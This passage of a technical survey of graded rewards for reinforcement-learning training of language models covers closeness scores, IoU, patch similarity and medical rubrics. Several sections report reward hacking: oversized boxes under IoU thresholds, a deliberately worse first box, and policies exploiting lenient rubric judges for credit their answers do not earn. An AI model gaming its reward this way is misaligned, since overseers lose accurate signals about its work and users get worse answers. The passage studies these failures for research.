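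In one ablation, Jha and Kumar removed only the credit for closeness, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 69.8 to 66.3 per cent, averaged over five runs. That was the largest drop for any component of their method. The effect is surprisingly large, since wrong answers can supply at most about 6 per cent of the total reward at the reported rates.

The drops from removing each of the nine components separately also add up to 18.5 points, although removing them all at once lowers performance by only 6.7. Jha and Kumar take this to mean that the components strengthen one another. The 3.5 points therefore measure what closeness adds to this particular combination, which also trains the small model to imitate a larger one token by token. Their main comparison has no run that adds only closeness to a binary reward.

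### What an uncertain model learns to answer

Graded scores also change which answer earns the highest average reward when the model doesn't know the right one. Suppose a model can't tell certain problems apart, and the true answer is 10 for 40 per cent of them, 20 for 35 per cent and 30 for 25 per cent. The best answer to give depends on how the trainer scores errors.

| Score | Best answer | Reason |
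|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 10 | The most probable value |
| Absolute error | 20 | The median |
| Squared error | 18.5 | The mean |
| Full credit within 5 of the truth | 15 | Covers both 10 and 20 |
| Relative error | 10 | Errors cost more when the true value is small |

To see why absolute error favours the median, imagine raising the answer by a small amount. The error shrinks on every problem whose true value is higher and grows by the same amount on all the others, so raising the answer helps until half the problems lie on each side. For squared error, the derivative of the average penalty is

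$$\frac{d}{dy}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y-a)^2\big] = 2\,\big(y - \mathbb{E}[a]\big),$$

which is zero when the answer $y$ equals the mean, here $0.4 \times 10 + 0.35 \times 20 + 0.25 \times 30 = 18.5$. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues from results like these that forecasters need to know in advance either the scoring rule or the quantity they should report, such as a mean or a median.

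Two of the best answers in the table, 15 and 18.5, are wrong on every problem. A policy trained on exact match would be right 40 per cent of the time. One trained on squared error would have smaller errors on average but would never be right.

CADENCE's formula doesn't produce this kind of compromise. Its score falls steeply at first and then flattens out as the error grows, so the best answer is always one of the values that might be true. With the beliefs above, the average closeness is 0.78 for an answer of 10, 0.74 for 20 and 0.72 for 18.5. Like relative error, the formula divides by the true value, which favours low answers. The extra reward for an exact answer also favours 10 here, the most probable value.

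F1 rewards a different kind of hedge, listing several possible answers. Suppose the three possibilities are one-word names, with the same probabilities as before. Giving only the most probable name earns an average F1 of 0.40. Giving the two most probable names earns $2/3$ whenever one of them is right, which is 75 per cent of the time, for an average of 0.50. Listing all three also earns 0.50. Under exact match, both lists would score 0.

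### Where being close is useful

Whether a compromise answer is a problem depends on what the answer is for. A forecast of 18.5 for tomorrow's electricity demand can still be useful if the true value is 20, as can a box that is a few pixels off when locating an object in a photograph. In measurement, forecasting and locating objects, a smaller error usually makes the output more useful, so a score that falls as the error grows reflects something the user wants. The trainer still has to consider which errors do more harm when choosing the score. If running short of electricity is worse than having a surplus, an underestimate should lose more reward than an overestimate of the same size.

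In most exact mathematics, a near miss has no value of its own. It deserves credit only if it shows that the model's method was nearly right, and the size of the error is often poor evidence of that. One of the problems that Clay and colleagues used for training asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both are zero at (0, 0), so the answer is $67 + 51 - 1 = 117$. CADENCE's formula would score some possible answers as follows.

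| Answer | How the model might reach it | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 118 | Counting (0, 0) twice | 0.99 |
| 100 | Guessing a round number | 0.87 |
| 67 | Finding only one of the two families of solutions | 0.70 |

The score for 118 is sensible, but a guess earns more than an attempt that completes much of the solution. Clay and colleagues instead gave credit for correct intermediate results on this problem, which makes their reward a process reward.

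Closeness could still carry some information on simpler problems, because a slip in the last line of a sum may well give an answer closer to the correct one than misunderstanding the question would. Before training, a trainer could check whether this happens often enough to be useful by comparing how far off the answers are in attempts with a sound method and in attempts without one.

### How easily models can exploit each measure

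In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) rates several graded rewards by how closely each score tracks the goal. The book describes training runs on one or a few GPUs, including many that failed.

| Task | Graded score | Does the score match the goal? | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Closeness of the value, or credit for steps | Sometimes | A wrong method can land near the number |
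| Answering questions by search | F1 | Partly | Words can overlap without answering the question |
| Locating objects | IoU | Essentially yes | Low |
| Code | Tests passed, or similarity to a reference | Mixed | Weak tests, or overfitting to the reference |

The example with 117 pairs supports the rating for mathematics. For search, the evidence comes from one of Verma's own agents, which retrieved passages and then answered questions. Its F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent. Hedged answers would produce this pattern, though Verma doesn't identify them as the cause. The book's explanation is that F1 ignored whether the retrieved passages supported an answer and how many searches the agent made, and that training on F1 alone led to needless searches.

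IoU is rated low on the argument that a model can only increase its overlap with the true box by locating the object better. Verma trained a model on RefCOCO, a dataset in which a phrase such as "the red cup on the left" describes the object to find. The average IoU rose from 0.321 to a peak of 0.881 at step 44 and was 0.790 at step 84, so a model can learn from this reward. But Verma doesn't report a matching run with a binary reward, and it's impossible to tell from the reward curve alone whether the model is exploiting the reward.

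Verma's argument is sound when the reward is the plain IoU of a single box, but trainers often use IoU in other ways. *OPERA* (2026), which trained a model to pick out objects in video, rewarded boxes whose IoU exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the reward reached about 0.75, but the model scored 26.7 on a standard measure of segmentation quality. With a threshold of 0.5, the reward reached 0.80 and the score was 53.3. At the lower threshold, boxes that were much too large could still earn the reward.

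This happens because a box that contains the whole object has an IoU equal to the object's area divided by the box's area. At a threshold of 0.3, the box can be more than three times as large as the object and still earn full reward. If the model can't tell which of two neighbouring objects of equal size is correct, choosing one at random earns an average of 0.5. A box around both has an IoU of 0.5 with either object, so it always earns full reward. Under plain IoU, the large box would also average 0.5, and the model would gain nothing by drawing it.

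Rewarding improvement in IoU can go wrong too. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that draws a first box and then a final one. In one variant of the training, part of the reward was

$$\max(0,\ \text{IoU}_{\text{final}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{initial}})$$

The first box improved for a while, then its IoU collapsed towards zero, because a worse first box left more room for improvement. The full method avoids this by also rewarding the first box and comparing the final box with a baseline computed before training, which the model can't lower.

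Averaging a reward over different tasks can also hide a loss on one of them. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical images with GRPO and a reward based on IoU and format. The average IoU rose by 0.37 points over 9,630 test cases. Object tracking gained 3.1 points, but the model got 4.6 points worse at recognising a named lesion or structure across very different images. The paper points out that IoU rewards overlap whether or not the model has identified the right finding. Since IoU fell on the recognition task, the result looks more like a trade-off between tasks than reward hacking.

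### Graded overlap or a threshold

The main argument for plain IoU over a threshold concerns small objects. A box of the right size that is 4 pixels off both horizontally and vertically has an IoU of 0.85 for an object 100 pixels wide and 0.22 for one 10 pixels wide. *MedLoc-R1* (2026) notes that with a fixed threshold such as 0.5, every attempt at a small lesion can fail, which makes the group degenerate. Plain IoU would still separate an attempt that scores 0.22 from one that scores 0.1. But it can't separate attempts that miss the lesion entirely, because any box that doesn't overlap the true one scores 0, however near it is.

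A graded reward isn't always better for visual tasks. *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation* (2026) added a reward for descriptions that distinguish the target from the rest of the image, and compared a binary version with two continuous ones. All three beat a baseline without this reward, and the binary version did best, 2.2 points above the baseline on one measure of overlap. The paper attributes the continuous versions' weaker results to noise and shifts of scale in their scores. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would amplify such noise. But the reward scored descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about IoU, which is calculated exactly and adds no noise of its own.

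### Similarity to a reference text

Clay and colleagues' film-line experiment shows both the benefit and the cost of edit distance. With this reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had failed to learn from exact matches came to produce the line nearly 50 per cent of the time. (The paper's text calls the exact-match run a complete failure, although its table gives 10 per cent.)

They also trained a version of the same model that had practised the line beforehand and already produced it 14 per cent of the time. The exact-match reward raised this to 98.7 per cent, and edit distance did worse. Clay and colleagues suggest that edit distance gives too little incentive to get the line exactly right. The line has 68 characters, so if the score is 1 minus the share of characters that need editing, a response with one wrong character still earns 0.985. A trainer could start with edit distance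 and switch to exact match once the model sometimes succeeds, as Sun and colleagues did with pass rates.

A film line has only one correct form, whereas a software bug usually has many correct fixes. *SWE-RL* (2025) nevertheless used similarity to a reference as its reward for repairing bugs. The attraction is that the trainer doesn't have to run any code, so any public repository with a record of past fixes can supply training problems. The policy receives a description of the bug and the relevant files, and writes a patch. A badly formatted patch earns −1. Any other patch earns its similarity to the one the human developers wrote, as computed by a standard Python tool:

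$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

Here $M$ is the number of characters that match in order, and $T$ is the total length of the two patches. The formula has the same form as F1.

The researchers trained two versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the same set-up, one with this similarity as its reward and the other with a binary reward for reproducing the developers' patch exactly. Both learned the format about equally well, but the similarity reward led to better repairs. The average binary reward was close to zero at the end of training, because developers' patches are too varied for the model to reproduce.

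The comparison is controlled, but the baseline is very weak. A binary reward usually gives 1 to any correct solution, whereas this one gave 0 to any correct patch that differed from the developers' by even one character. The result shows that rewarding similarity works better than a reward the model almost never receives, but not that it works better than a reward based on running the tests.

Similarity can also rank patches in the wrong order. Suppose the correct line is `if count <= limit:`. The line `if count < limit:` is wrong when the two numbers are equal, but its similarity to the correct line is 0.97. The line `if not count > limit:` is equivalent to the correct one for ordinary numbers but scores only 0.82. *SWE-RL* acknowledges that its reward may discourage the model from exploring equivalent solutions.

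*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried to fix this by using a 72-billion-parameter model to score how similar two patches are in meaning. The paper compared these scores with the text similarity from *SWE-RL* as rewards for training a 14-billion-parameter model, and also tested setting every score below 0.5 to zero. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified problems that the trained model solved, averaged over four attempts.

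| Reward | Correct files supplied | Files found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7 | 38.8 |
| Text similarity | 42.6 | 41.2 |
| Text similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| Semantic similarity | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Semantic similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.9 | 42.1 |

Semantic similarity did slightly better in both settings. Removing low scores seemed to help text similarity but not semantic similarity, which *Nemotron-Cascade* takes as a sign that low text-similarity scores give unreliable guidance. That is plausible, since a patch that shares little text with a correct fix may be irrelevant or may be a different correct fix. But the benchmark has 500 problems, so a difference of 0.4 points is only two problems. The comparison also doesn't include an exact-match reward or one based on running tests.

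*Satori-SWE* (2025) got a less favourable result with the text-matching reward from *SWE-RL*. Training on it reduced syntax errors but didn't make the model better at working out the fix. Training with a learned reward model instead led to many more solved problems but also more syntax errors. This is what we'd expect if text similarity mostly rewards a patch for looking like the developers' code, which a model can achieve without understanding the bug.

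## Turning rubric items into one reward

Similarity to a reference text is a poor score when good answers can differ widely, as they do for most medical questions. A rubric lists the points in the reference so that a judge can look for them in any wording. The trainer then has to combine the judge's verdicts into one number.

### From a medical question to a score

One question in Gunjal and colleagues' training set is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old, 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer first calculates the dose that would correct the whole imbalance, which is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq, the unit for such doses). It then recommends starting with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky.

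A language model wrote the rubric from the question and this reference answer. It was instructed to write 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough to check on its own. Essential criteria get a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. Pitfalls, which describe common mistakes, get −1 or −2. The table shows shortened versions of five of the seven items it wrote.

| Item | Label | Weight |
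|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the full dose | Essential | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 5 |
| Explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | Important | 4 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 3 |
| Fails to mention the risks of correcting too fast | Pitfall | −1 |

The judge reads the finished answer and decides whether each item applies. With $c_j(y) = 1$ if item $j$ applies to answer $y$ and 0 if it doesn't, the usual reward, in the form used by *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), is

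$$R_{\text{sum}}(y) = \operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(y)}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}\right)$$

The denominator contains only the positive weights, here 17, so an answer with every merit and no fault scores exactly 1. The clip raises negative totals to 0. Suppose the policy writes four answers:

- The complete answer meets all four positive items and mentions the risks, so it scores 17/17 = 1.
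- The overdose has the same calculation and explanation but recommends 150 mEq *an hour* for four hours, or 600 mEq in all. It fails only the dose item and scores 12/17 = 0.71.
- The short answer recommends 150 mEq over four hours and explains that a faster correction would be risky, but shows no calculation. It scores 9/17 = 0.53.
- The bare answer gives the right dose and nothing else. It earns 5 points and loses 1 for the pitfall, which makes 4/17 = 0.24.

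For training, Gunjal and colleagues reworded the pitfalls as merits, such as "mentions the risks". This changes less than it seems to. If $q$ is 1 when the answer avoids the pitfall and 0 otherwise, the penalty is

$$-|w|\,(1-q) = |w|\,q - |w|$$

The last term is the same for every answer to the question, so subtracting the group's average removes it. The total weight also changes, but GRPO cancels that when it divides by the standard deviation. The two wordings therefore give the same advantages as long as the judge treats them alike and no score falls below 0. Clipping raises any score below 0 to 0, so a poor answer can get the same score as a poor answer with an added fault.

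Rubrics can also come from people. Gunjal and colleagues compared physicians' rubrics with model-written ones by training on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of clinical conversations with criteria from physicians, and testing on 1,000 others. Physicians' rubrics led to a score of 34.8 per cent. Model-written rubrics led to 35.9 per cent when the model saw reference answers and 32.0 per cent when it didn't, so access to a good answer mattered more than whether a person wrote the rubric.

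### How the judge marks the items

The trainer can call the judge separately for each item or ask for all the verdicts at once. Separate calls should keep a strong impression on one item from affecting the verdict on the next, but they take a lot of compute. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and had an average of 7.5 items, so separate calls would require an average of 120 calls each time a question came up in training.

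Some studies use even more compute for each verdict. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the judge marks each item 25 times on a scale from 0 to 100, and the trainer averages the marks to reduce noise. If a program can check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the trainer averages the program's verdict with the judge's. Grading pairs of responses this way took 92 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Using five marks per item instead of 25 took 40 hours and worked about as well on two of three benchmarks.

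In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model only to extract the value from the response when a rubric item has a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock in an image. An ordinary program then compares that value with the correct one, which the language model never sees. For items that need interpretation, the judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1.

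The judge can also combine the rubric items itself, by reading the whole rubric and returning one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. With implicit aggregation, the trainer needs no numerical weights but can't trace a low score to a particular item.

### Preventing strengths from offsetting a dangerous fault

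Under the weighted sum, the answer recommending the overdose scores 0.71 and the safe short answer scores 0.53. If a group contains four of each, GRPO gives every overdose answer an advantage of +1 and every safe answer −1, so the model learns to recommend the overdose.

The instructions for writing the rubric describe a response that lacks an essential item as invalid. The weighted sum doesn't enforce this, because it treats the missing item as a loss of five points that other items can make up. A gate does enforce it. If $E$ is the set of items that an answer must meet, the gated reward is

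$$R_{\text{gate}}(y) = R_{\text{sum}}(y)\prod_{j \in E} c_j(y)$$

One failure in $E$ makes the product 0, whatever the other items score. With only the dose item in $E$, the answer with the overdose scores 0 and the short answer still scores 0.53.

Methods differ in which failures trigger the gate. Yu and colleagues cancel the reward if the response fails any essential item or only partly meets two or more. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns image descriptions, cancels rubric credit when the judge confirms a pitfall. *CARE* (2026) applies its veto only to items designed to catch reward hacking, and cites earlier rubric-based work in which similar vetoes were effective.

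A gate's effect depends heavily on which items are labelled essential. The bicarbonate rubric also labels the formula essential, so a gate on every essential item would give the safe short answer 0, the same as the overdose answer. A wrong verdict also does more harm under a gate. If the judge mistakenly fails the dose item, a complete answer loses 0.29 under the sum but its whole reward under the gate. Gates also bring back degenerate groups. If the policy gets the dose right only 5 per cent of the time, all eight answers in a group will score 0 about 66 per cent of the time.

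A less drastic option is to group related items and give credit for a group only if every item in it holds. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes this for medical rubrics. With $q_i = 1$ when the answer complies with item $i$ (for a pitfall, by avoiding it), the reward is

$$R_{\text{group}}(y) = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i(y)}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

where $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$. In the example, the dose, the explanation and the risks could form one group with a weight of 10, and the formula and the patient's data another with a weight of 8.

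| Answer | Weighted sum | Two groups | Gate on the dose | All items required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Overdose | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with the reason | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Bare dose | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Grouping scores the short answer only slightly above the answer with the overdose, because the latter still gets full credit for its calculation. It also scores the bare but safe answer below the one with the overdose, which the gate doesn't do.

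Grouping changes how much the policy gains by improving on each item. Suppose the policy always explains the partial correction and mentions the risks, but gets the dose right only 20 per cent of the time. Explaining the partial correction adds $4/17 \approx 0.24$ to the average reward under the sum, but only $10/18 \times 0.2 \approx 0.11$ under grouping, because the explanation then counts only when the dose is right. Always getting the dose right, rather than never, adds 0.29 under the sum and 0.56 under grouping.

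### Training with the same items combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested these ideas by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts. A judge not used in training scored the answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses HealthBench's criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The results are averages of three runs.

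| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Groups, rewritten | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Groups, rewritten, four levels of credit each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One all-or-nothing group, rewritten | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The second, third and fourth rows use the same criteria, so the gain of nine to eleven points in appropriateness comes from how the reward combines them. Every trained model still scores far below the untrained one on appropriateness, largely because a long answer can earn points even when it buries the main decision.

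The rewritten groups differ in content as well as structure, because a language model turned each group into a single description and added a failure clause. This clause names something that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. On science questions, the rewriting mattered more. Regrouping the original items or asking for an overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

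None of these runs used a gate on a single essential item, so they don't show whether a gate would beat grouping. They do suggest that adjusting the weights helps little. A reweighted sum scored 25.3 for appropriateness, no better than the original. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that removing the importance labels didn't hurt. The score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts was 38.8 per cent without them and 37.2 per cent with them. In the bicarbonate example, doubling the weight of the dose would put the short answer above the overdose, but a trainer can't check every rubric for such reversals by hand.

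### A share of the items or all of them

The strictest way to combine the verdicts is to give a reward of 1 if the response meets every item and 0 otherwise. This suits instruction following, since a user who asks for seven things usually wants all seven. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines an acceptable response as one that meets every item on its checklist, although it trains on a weighted average.

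An all-or-nothing reward also gives no credit for meeting only the easy items. Under a fractional reward, as under a pass rate, a policy that never meets the hardest item can outscore one that sometimes meets every item.

The drawback is that a single wrong verdict can change the whole reward. If the judge is right on 92 per cent of items and its errors are independent, all ten verdicts on a response are right only $0.92^{10} \approx 43$ per cent of the time, so a response that meets all ten items gets its reward less than half the time. Yu and colleagues' trained judge, tested on rubrics with about three items each, was right on 95.0 per cent of items and 87.3 per cent of whole rubrics, close to the 85 per cent that independent errors would give.

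However, the errors of an all-or-nothing reward are lopsided. A response that misses one item gets the reward only if the judge errs on that item and no other, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. The table shows how this affects a comparison between a response that meets all ten items and one that meets nine.

| Outcome of the comparison | Fractional reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|
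| Better response scores higher | 63% | 42% |
| Tie | 25% | 56% |
| Worse response scores higher | 12% | 2% |

The all-or-nothing reward gives the two responses the same score more often, but it seldom ranks them in the wrong order. It is much less useful for weaker responses. If one response meets eight items and another meets five, both get an all-or-nothing reward of 0 more than 99 per cent of the time, while the fractional reward ranks them correctly about 95 per cent of the time. Which reward is noisier therefore depends on how good the policy's responses already are.

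In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards and a hybrid that averages them. They trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions, using the same kind of rubric and judge for each reward. The table gives the percentage of test responses that met every item, for instructions given in a single message, carried over from earlier in a conversation, or placed in the system prompt, which sets general rules for the model.

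| Reward | Single message | Carried over | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fractional | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The all-or-nothing reward has the best average, 4.5 points above the fractional one. The three hybrid scores average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, so at least one figure in that row must be wrong, and it's unclear whether the hybrid came second. Oddly, the model trained with the fractional reward got 11 points worse on single messages but 13 points better on carried-over instructions. The hybrid reward produced smaller changes in the same directions, while the all-or-nothing reward improved all three scores.

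The benchmark also counts only responses that meet every item, the same criterion as the all-or-nothing reward. Since the untrained model already met every item on about half the test prompts, full successes were probably common enough in training to learn from. He and colleagues suggest that the fractional reward was noisier because it passes on the judge's errors on individual items. The calculation above supports this for a policy that often meets all or nearly all the items. They call the comparison preliminary, and it doesn't show what would happen on rubrics that the model almost never completes.

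The last two rows of the medical table offer later evidence. When the judge could give each rewritten group one of four levels of credit instead of pass or fail, the results hardly changed (36.3 and 35.1, against 36.8 and 35.0). This is a fairly clean test of finer scoring. Merging everything into one pass-or-fail verdict left appropriateness unchanged but lowered coverage by 1.5 points. In about two thirds of the rollout groups, every rollout then received the same reward, which may explain the loss. But the judge in that run gave a single verdict on a rewritten description, so the reward didn't depend on ten separate verdicts all being right.

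### Telling the judge what to look for

The best-known results on rubric training compare rubrics with other kinds of grading, so they provide little evidence about resolution. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the simplest baseline, the judge received only the question and the answer and scored the answer from 1 to 10. In another, it also received a reference answer.

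Implicit aggregation was the most successful rubric method, with relative gains over direct marking of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Both methods use the same ten-point scale, so the gain comes from telling the judge what to look for. Implicit aggregation also did better overall than the weighted sum, even though the sum can take far more than ten values. This matches the later medical study, where an overall mark scored almost eleven points higher on appropriateness than the sum.

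The size of the rubric's advantage depends on both the marking method it is compared with and the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues trained on HealthBench prompts, the model scored 23.9 per cent with direct marking, 31.7 with marking against a reference answer, and 35.9 with the rubric. Much of the benefit thus came from showing the judge a good answer in any form. With a small judge, Qwen-7B-Instruct, rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the score rose only from 24.9 to 25.0.

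A fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. Using only the essential items also lowered the score, from 37.2 to 34.9 per cent. Dropping the other items removes whole topics from the grading and also leaves fewer possible totals, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* made a similar comparison for instruction-following. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses collected in advance, with one response in each pair marked as better. A 72-billion-parameter judge model chose the better response either by scoring each checklist item or by giving one overall score without a checklist. The table shows the share of FollowBench prompts on which the trained model met every constraint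 and the share of InFoBench requirements it met.

| Training | FollowBench | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 |
| Judge with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 |

The judge gave marks from 0 to 100 in both cases, so here too the checklist changed what the judge graded. DPO also uses only which response in a pair is better. A finer score can help choose or filter pairs, but the size of the gap between two scores doesn't directly affect the update, whereas it can in RLOO.

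The better checklist came from showing a language model several responses of varying quality and asking it to list the ways they could fail. A checklist extracted from the instruction alone gave 72.8 per cent on FollowBench and 84.3 on InFoBench, so the gain on FollowBench depended on including failures that the instruction doesn't spell out.

### Rubrics added to a checkable reward

Some tasks have a correct answer that a program can check, along with other qualities worth grading. Yu and colleagues studied such tasks with Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that takes images and text. They trained it on three collections of problems, using either ordinary RLVR or their rubric method, and compared the resulting models on 15 benchmarks.

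| Training collection | RLVR | Rubric method |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The untrained model scored 73.5. The gains over RLVR are consistent but small. For each model, Yu and colleagues reported the best of ten saved versions, chosen by its average on the same 15 benchmarks, so the scores in both columns are somewhat inflated.

The rubric method adds new criteria, finer scores and a gate on essential items, and it stretches the scores on each item within a group. For example, if three transcriptions of a text have similarities of 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99 to the correct one, all above the pass mark, their scores become 0.50, 0.79 and 1. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't do this because it rescales only the total, so an item with small differences is still overshadowed by the others. Because the method makes all these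 changes at once, the comparison with RLVR can't separate their effects.

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) changed the reward in stages, which makes their results easier to interpret. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find passages containing the answer. Experts first graded about 100 rewrites and explained their judgments. The rubric based on these explanations has four criteria, each marked 0, 1 or 2: keeping the question's intent (weight 0.35), naming the key entities (0.25), being specific (0.25) and being well formed (0.15).

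The first reward was binary and depended only on whether the search found a passage with the answer. The second was graded by how many such passages the search found and how high they ranked. The third blended the graded reward with the rubric score. The table shows how many groups of eight rewrites received different scores before training, and how often the search found an answer in its top three passages after training.

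| Reward | Groups with different scores | Answer in top three |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search result | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search result and rubric | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The graded reward differs from the binary one mainly in giving finer-grained scores, although it also penalizes rewrites that drop important words or are badly formatted. With it, the success rate rose by four points, but only to the level reached without rewriting the question. Adding the rubric raised the rate by two more points while barely changing how many groups had different scores. This second gain therefore probably came from grading new qualities, not from giving the model more groups to learn from.

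The result held when Bansal and colleagues varied the rubric's share of the reward. With shares of 15, 30 and 45 per cent, the search found an answer 74.0, 73.6 and 73.9 per cent of the time. They also had a second model answer the questions from the retrieved passages. Two judges that hadn't seen the rubric preferred the answers based on passages retrieved after rubric training, but the improvement was small, from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

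## How models exploit rubric scores

A rubric score can rise during training without the answers getting any better. One cause is a judge that credits items the answer doesn't meet. If an answer to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 mEq an hour, and the judge credits the dose item because the number 150 appears, the model receives reward for recommending an overdose. The other cause is an incomplete rubric. Even a perfect judge won't penalize an answer for inventing a drug interaction if no rubric item covers invented facts.

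In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured both problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs more to run, and kept all other settings the same.

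### Credit for items that an answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues checked for mistaken credit by having a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers with the same rubrics and instructions. The panel's grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of items in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science, and most of its errors came from giving credit where the panel gave none.

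An error rate measured before training doesn't show what the policy learns to do with the errors. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore checked the policy every 25 updates and picked out the items that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, n_j(t)\, u_j(t)}{\sum_j w_j\, n_j(t)}$$

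The sums run over all items of all test prompts. Here $n_j(t)$ is 1 if item $j$ is newly credited at check $t$, and $u_j(t)$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits ten items of equal weight. If all three panel members reject four of them and only two members reject a fifth, the rate is 40 per cent, because the fifth rejection isn't unanimous. If the panel is right whenever it is unanimous, the rate is a lower bound on the share of new credit that is mistaken.

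| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge in science, most of the new credit was mistaken from the first check. With the strong judge, the mistaken share didn't trend upward in either field, but it was still about a fifth. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge on larger policy models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the mistaken share again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points.

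The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge, because a judge's verdicts vary from one check to the next, and once genuine improvement slows, lucky verdicts make up more of the new credit. But other measurements show that the answers did get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues computed HealthBench scores with GPT-4.1 as the grader. In the medical run with the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent over the first 200 updates, then fell to 27.7 by update 450. (The paper says this fall cancelled 25 per cent of the gain, but its own figures give 19.) With the strong judge, the score at update 450 was 31.6.

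Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 mistaken credits and had a language model describe what went wrong in each. They sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples in the table are invented and use the bicarbonate question.

| Judge's error | Share | Item | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of an item as the whole | 36.0% | Gives the dose and explains why treatment starts with a partial correction | The dose, with no explanation |
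| Treats something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | States that correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous | "Give the infusion slowly" |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | "150 mEq an hour for four hours" |

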